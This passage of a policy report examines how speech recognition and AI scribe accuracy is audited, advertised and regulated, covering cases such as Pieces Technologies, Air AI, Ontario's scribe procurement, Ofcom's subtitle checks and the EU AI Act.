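Deaf and hard-of-hearing people who rely on captions often can't use the sound to notice or correct a mistake. Kuhn and colleagues designed their 2023 test of eleven services with these readers in mind. They chose 90 lecture recordings of about three minutes each, with decent audio and one speaker at a time, so conditions were better than in many real lectures.

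The average error rate was 7.0% for native English speakers, 10.2% for people speaking English as a second language and 15.3% for German speakers. At the recordings' average pace of 148 words a minute, 7% means about ten errors a minute. Whisper, the most accurate service for native English speakers, would have made about four. Error rates also varied widely between recordings. One service got 53.8% of the words wrong on a single English recording, and each of seven services was the most accurate on at least one of the 30 recordings by native speakers. A university that chose the service with the lowest average error rate would still have given some students poor captions.

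A low WER doesn't guarantee good captions. The researchers removed punctuation and capitals before scoring, as most testers do, although both help readers follow a lecture. WER also doesn't measure whether captions appear in time and identify the right speaker. A university couldn't rely on the services' own confidence scores to find the bad passages either, since these often failed to match the actual accuracy. Kuhn and colleagues recommend studies with deaf and hard-of-hearing users, whom their own test did not include.

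### What vendors publish about groups of speakers

A useful disclosure would name the groups, describe the recordings and give an error rate for each group, including a comparison group. Vendors have published some of this information. In 2021, Speechmatics gave its accuracy for African American and children's voices, but not for white speakers or adults. Kuhn and colleagues write that the company later reported that its recogniser was most accurate for people aged 28 to 36 and least accurate for those aged 60 to 81.

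AssemblyAI publishes more detail, with separate error rates for several accents and for African American English, but a reader can't use them to work out how much worse the product is for Black speakers. The accent sets contain read sentences, while the African American English recordings, from CORAAL, are long interviews, which are harder to transcribe whoever is speaking. Interviews with white speakers, recorded and scored the same way, would allow the comparison.

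Companies listed on US stock exchanges must also tell investors about important risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 harmful incidents involving AI with the filings of the companies responsible. In half of the cases, the company had not named that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. The filings had covered the type of risk behind 67% of system failures but only some cases of discrimination, the category closest to unequal error rates.

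Buyers therefore can't rely on these filings to learn which speakers a product serves badly. The companies may still have followed the rules, which require them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. Poor transcripts for some customers may not affect profits much.

### Whether audits have changed products

There is little direct evidence that an audit made a commercial recogniser fairer. HKS Spotlight's *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition Systems* lists the effects of the 2020 audit as 44 news stories in 36 outlets, a spoken-word poem and continuing advice to groups that contacted the researchers, but doesn't report that any error rate fell as a result.

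According to Mei and colleagues, OpenAI based the text normaliser released with Whisper on the cleaning steps in the 2020 audit of racial disparities. Many vendors and leaderboards now use that normaliser in ordinary product testing.

It also seems to have influenced research inside Google. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), whose team included Google researchers and one of the 2020 auditors, studied how recognition errors affect African American users and found that the errors made them feel excluded. The study is evidence that Google took the problem seriously, but not that its recogniser improved.

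Researchers have since used the audit's recordings to build better systems. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) trains software to detect African American English using speech from CORAAL and YouTube. Training on CORAAL could help speakers, but it makes CORAAL a weaker test of commercial products, because outsiders usually can't check whether a product was trained on it.

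The two Whisper settings are a clearer example of a product change that reduced a known harm, though users have to switch them on. Wright and colleagues don't say whether an audit prompted OpenAI to add them.

A further difficulty is that the products keep changing, sometimes without notice, while researchers write up their results.

| Audit | Speech tested | Services | Tested | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
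| Koenecke and colleagues | 115 speakers | 5 | Spring 2019 | March 2020 |
| Kuhn and colleagues | 90 lecture recordings | 11 | June 2023 | December 2023 |
| Mei and colleagues | 537 speakers | 6 | October 2023 | June 2026 |
| Alsayegh and Masood | 8 speakers | 8 | September 2025 | 2026 |

In the 32 months between Mei and colleagues' test and its publication, Google released two new generations of the model they had tested. The researchers also switched Microsoft's product from its default mode, which stopped transcribing during the long pauses typical of aphasia, to one that continued through them. It still came last, and customers who kept the default would have had even worse transcripts.

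Audits can change AI products outside speech. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a case in which providers narrowed their systems' error gaps after an independent audit made the gaps public. To show the same effect in speech products, researchers would have to test the audited products before and after publication, using new recordings each time, and compare them with products the audit left out. If both groups improved equally, general progress would be the more likely explanation.

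## What regulators and public buyers have checked

An academic auditor can publish a vendor's error rates but can't make the vendor show its evidence or withdraw an advertisement. Regulators can demand both, and public buyers can refuse to approve a product, but they have seldom used these powers to find out how accurate speech products are.

### What the law requires of "most accurate"

US advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim before they publish it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US law against deceptive advertising, calls this evidence a "reasonable basis". Under an FTC policy statement (1984), a company without a reasonable basis breaks the law even if its claim later turns out to be true, although the agency will often not sue in that case. The amount of evidence required depends on factors including the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing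 and what experts in the field consider reasonable. If an advertisement mentions tests, the company needs at least those tests. It also needs support for anything else a reasonable reader would take the advertisement to imply.

According to the FTC's guide for businesses, an advertisement can also deceive by leaving something out, if the omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, a guide from the law firm Kelley Drye, adds that a test should fit the specific claim and its result should be statistically significant at the 95% level.

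In April 2026, Microsoft called its model "the most accurate transcription model in the world". Taken literally, that claim would require results for the current version of every serious rival, on the kinds of speech that customers transcribe, and a lead too large to be due to chance. Microsoft's first place among five models on FLEURS falls well short of that.

Microsoft could reply that it named the test below the headline and that its customers are software developers, who know what FLEURS is. That might help, because the FTC asks how an advertisement affects a reasonable consumer "in the circumstances" and considers its intended audience. No regulator has accused Microsoft of breaking the law by making this claim.

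Advertisers may boast without evidence if the boast is too vague to test. Lawyers call this puffery. *Types of Claims* gives "Better Ingredients, Better Pizza" as an example, and The Fashion Law quotes a US court's view that the difference between fact and puffery "rests in the specificity or generality of the claim". A vendor that promised "the world's best voice AI" would probably be safe. "Most accurate" is harder to defend as puffery because accuracy can be measured, and harder still when the vendor prints a word error rate beside it.

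The National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's own complaints body, has treated "most accurate" as a claim that needs proof. BBB National Programs' *NeatReceipts, Cardscan Participate in NAD forum* describes a case in which a company had called its business card scanner the "most accurate". NAD found that the evidence as a whole didn't support the company's claims of superior performance and recommended dropping the phrase. The company disagreed but had already stopped using it. The case is a fairly close parallel to speech recognition, because a card scanner turns images into text much as a speech recogniser turns sound into text.

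An advertising claim can be challenged even if it cites an outside test. In November 2021, the National Advertising Division (NAD) recommended that T-Mobile stop claiming to have the most reliable 5G network "according to" the testing company umlaut, as BBB National Programs reported. T-Mobile said it would appeal. A speech vendor that advertises its leaderboard rank could face the same objection if the leaderboard doesn't measure what the vendor claims.

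No regulator or advertising board appears to have ruled on a published comparison of word error rates. Web searches found no NAD ruling on speech recognition, but the searches were not thorough and did not cover the UK's Advertising Standards Authority. A regulator may also have made inquiries privately. The FTC asks advertisers for their evidence in private and expects to publicize such investigations only rarely before they are complete.

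Customers can also challenge accuracy claims in court. In August 2012, a buyer brought a class action in California against the software company Nuance and the retailer Fry's Electronics over advertisements that Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program, recognised speech with 99% accuracy. The suit came from a customer rather than a regulator or public buyer, and its filing did not establish whether the figure was accurate.

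Complaints to NAD often come from competitors, and AT&T filed the one about umlaut's test. Speech vendors know each other's products well enough to file complaints too, but a vendor that calls its own product the most accurate would risk a complaint in return.

### Pieces Technologies and its hallucination rate

The closest a US regulator has come to challenging a published error rate is a Texas case about written clinical notes. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts notes for hospital staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same rate. The state attorney general's office investigated and alleged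 that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

Texas doesn't appear to have published an error rate of its own, so outsiders can't tell how far off it thought the company was. Supporting the advertised rate would have taken an enormous amount of checking. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no severe hallucination in n summaries is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 100,000, a tester who found none would need

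n ≈ 3 / p = 300,000 summaries

Checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take clinicians 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to check. A program could pick out suspicious summaries for people to review, but then the measured error rate would depend on what the program missed. The rate would also depend on what counts as "severe" and on whether the company counted errors per summary, per sentence or per word.

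The settlement requires Pieces to explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor support them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The agreement lasts five years. It imposed no fine, although Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). Holland & Knight (2024) reported that the settlement was an "assurance of voluntary compliance", which the parties asked a court to approve in late August 2024, and that Texas gave up its claims over the metrics in return.

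Pieces denied any wrongdoing. The company told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The press release, Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), did use stronger language than the agreement. It referred to a series of "false" statements, while the agreement used the phrase "likely inaccurate". No court ruled on whether the rate was accurate.

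### Air AI's voice agent

The FTC's best-known case about a voice agent was mostly about money. In August 2025, the agency sued Air AI, an Arizona company that sold business coaching, a voice agent sometimes called Odin, and licences to resell the agent. Customers paid up to $100,000 for a licence. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) quotes the company's promise that the agent could hold 10- to 40-minute phone conversations that "sound like a REAL human, with infinite memory, perfect recall".

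The FTC alleged that the agent often couldn't place calls, schedule appointments or take down email addresses. The FTC also described one customer who spent months building a test agent for a construction company. That agent read out parts of the script that were not meant to be spoken, hung up moments after people answered, and had trouble transcribing even basic information about callers. When someone asked a question the customer hadn't prepared for, it made up an answer.

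These are complaints from users, and the FTC reported no test of how often the agent failed. Two of the four counts concerned promised earnings and refunds, and a third concerned disclosure rules for selling business opportunities. Only the remaining count, under the telemarketing rules, covered the agent's performance, and it also covered refunds and earnings. The FTC could probably have won on the refunds alone by proving that the company had promised them and not paid.

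Air AI settled FTC charges on 24 March 2026, according to National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). The proposed order set a judgment of $18 million but suspended most of it because the company and its operators couldn't pay. They had to pay $50,000, and the FTC banned them from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about any product, but they can still sell a voice agent.

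DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) counts the case against Air AI as the FTC's twelfth about exaggerated AI claims since 2024. About seven of the twelve involved business opportunities or coaching. Such cases are easier to prove than one about which of two speech recognisers makes fewer errors on noisy calls, and the victims have usually lost more money.

### How Ontario tested AI scribes

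Public buyers can test a product before anyone uses it, as Ontario did with AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's notes. In April 2025, the procurement agency Supply Ontario set up a list of approved vendors from which doctors and other health workers can buy. In May 2026, the province's auditor general published a review criticizing how the agency had chosen the vendors.

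Vendors first declared that they met certain requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored each vendor out of 530 points, and a vendor needed at least 371 for approval. The table groups the criteria given in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
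|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 89 |
| Security, including outside audit reports | 93 | 55 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, including conversations with several speakers | 47 | 43 |
| Price, training and other business matters | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the medical notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

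Accuracy was worth 4% of the total score, an eighth as much as having a presence in Ontario, and vendors did not need a minimum score for it. The average approved vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed with 393 points.

For the accuracy test, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. The vendors ran the recordings through their own software and sent back the notes, which medical professionals assessed. Notes from 12 of the 20 approved products named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Notes from nine contained made-up information, such as a referral for therapy, blood tests that nobody had ordered, or a statement that there were "no masses found". Seventeen products missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two conversations, and six did so in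 both. All 20 made at least one of these errors.

The vendors worked without supervision and only had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the notes. The auditor general warned that a vendor could have processed a recording several times and picked the best result. If a product invents something in half of its notes on a given recording, a vendor that made five attempts would have a 1 − 0.5^5 = 97% chance of getting at least one note without an invention. The auditor general doesn't allege that any vendor did this, but if some did, their products are worse than the results suggest.

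Two recordings are enough to show that a problem exists but not to measure how common it is. The test can't distinguish a product that got one drug name wrong from one that would get drug names wrong every day. The results also don't show which part of the software failed. The speech recogniser could have transcribed the drug's name wrongly, or the language model could have changed it when writing the note. No doctors wrote notes on the same two conversations, so the test doesn't show whether the products did worse than doctors would.

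Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, replied that the mistakes happened during the province's review of the products, and not "in operational use with doctors", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is correct, but the review was meant to find out how the products would perform in use, and Ontario approved all 20. A better defence is that the products have changed. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, notes that the findings apply to tools available through the summer of 2025.

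Supply Ontario also largely took vendors' word on security and bias. Eleven of the 20 vendors didn't provide the outside security audits or certificates it had asked for. It asked vendors to describe how they prevented bias but didn't ask for test results, although a scribe that mishears patients with certain accents could put wrong information in their records. A group of Ontario doctors who use scribes wrote in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that this reliance on unverified information from vendors was the audit's most significant finding.

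The agency accepted most of the recommendations. It will ask for bias test results and consider live demonstrations. It also agreed to set minimum scores, though its reply mentions them only for security and privacy. It rejected the advice to give accuracy, bias and security more weight, arguing that the mandatory and scored requirements together gave them enough, though vendors had met the mandatory ones by self-declaration.

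### What other health services and public bodies ask for

According to the Ontario auditor general's summary, NHS England's guidance of April 2025 tells hospitals and clinicians to use only scribes that their makers have registered as Class I medical devices with the UK's medicines and devices regulator. Suppliers must also meet clinical requirements meant to establish accuracy. This makes suppliers legally responsible for their safety evidence. However, Class I is the lowest-risk class, and manufacturers generally declare for themselves that such a device complies, so registration doesn't mean that the regulator has tested how accurately a scribe records drug names.

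Britain's Ministry of Justice uses a system called Justice Transcribe to transcribe and summarise meetings between probation officers and offenders. The ministry regularly reports how many meetings the system has summarised and roughly how much time it has saved, but Harrington and colleagues found no measure of accuracy in these reports. Time saved is a poor substitute for accuracy because officers save the most time when they don't check the summaries.

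American hospitals adopted scribes built on OpenAI's Whisper before there was much outside evidence about them. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language and acknowledged that Whisper can invent text, as academic auditors had found. But its tool deleted the original audio, which the company said was to protect patients' data, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in a transcript could not check it against the recording. OpenAI advised against using Whisper for high-risk decisions.

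All these buyers rely on a person to catch the mistakes. Under Ontario's guidelines, doctors are supposed to review each note, but the software didn't require them to confirm that they had. Harrington and colleagues describe research on why even careful reviews can fail. Someone who has already read a transcript tends to hear its wording in the recording, and reviewers often see only a summary. A doctor checking a note at the end of the day usually has no recording and has to remember, for example, whether the patient mentioned anxiety.

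### Subtitles that somebody checks

Broadcasting has a better system of checks. In 2014 and 2015, the UK regulator Ofcom required broadcasters to measure the quality of their live subtitles, which people often produced by repeating the speech to a recogniser. Ofcom chose the programme samples, the broadcasters scored them, and academics at the University of Roehampton checked the scoring. Broadcasters therefore couldn't choose their easiest programmes or score their own mistakes leniently without an outside check.

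The score came from the NER model, which weights errors by how much harm they do:

accuracy = (N − E − R) / N

N is the number of words in the subtitles, E is the total for editing errors (such as leaving out a fact), and R is the total for recognition errors. A minor error counts as 0.25, a standard one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. A serious error gives viewers false information that they have no reason to doubt. A score of 98% counts as acceptable.

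Suppose two programmes have 1,000 words of subtitles each. The first has 40 minor errors, which together count as 10, so it scores 99% and passes. The second has 25 serious errors, so it scores 97.5% and fails. If each error affects one word, the first has a word error rate of 4% and the second 2.5%, so the ordinary measure would rank the second higher. People have to judge how serious each error is, which is expensive. They can also disagree, so Ofcom wanted a second group to check the scores.

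Ofcom published the results but didn't fine broadcasters that scored below 98%. Canada's regulator has required English-language broadcasters to reach 98% on live programmes since 2019, measured with its own version of the method. The duty falls on the broadcaster in both countries, so a company that sells the recogniser is affected only if its customer complains or switches to a competitor.

### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

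The European Union's AI Act will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems to state in the instructions for use the systems' accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The systems will also have to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. Speech recognition isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the list includes assessing job applicants, sorting emergency calls, recognising people's emotions, and evaluating evidence for the police.

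The vendor of a product that transcribes job interviews and scores the candidates would therefore normally have to declare the product's accuracy. A company selling the same speech recogniser as a general online service would not, but it would have to give the interview product's vendor the information needed to comply. A tool that only transcribes the interviews might also be exempt, because the Act excludes some systems that perform a narrow procedural task. A medical scribe would be covered if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment under EU law, but ordinary dictation software for doctors probably doesn't count as one.

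The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The Act doesn't say which recordings a company must test on or how it must score them, and most sellers of systems on the list will assess their own compliance. A vendor could declare a word error rate of 4% on recordings it made itself, and a customer couldn't compare that with a rival's 6% on real phone calls. But the figure would become part of a legal document. A company that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a vendor would have good reason to record how it arrived at the 4%.
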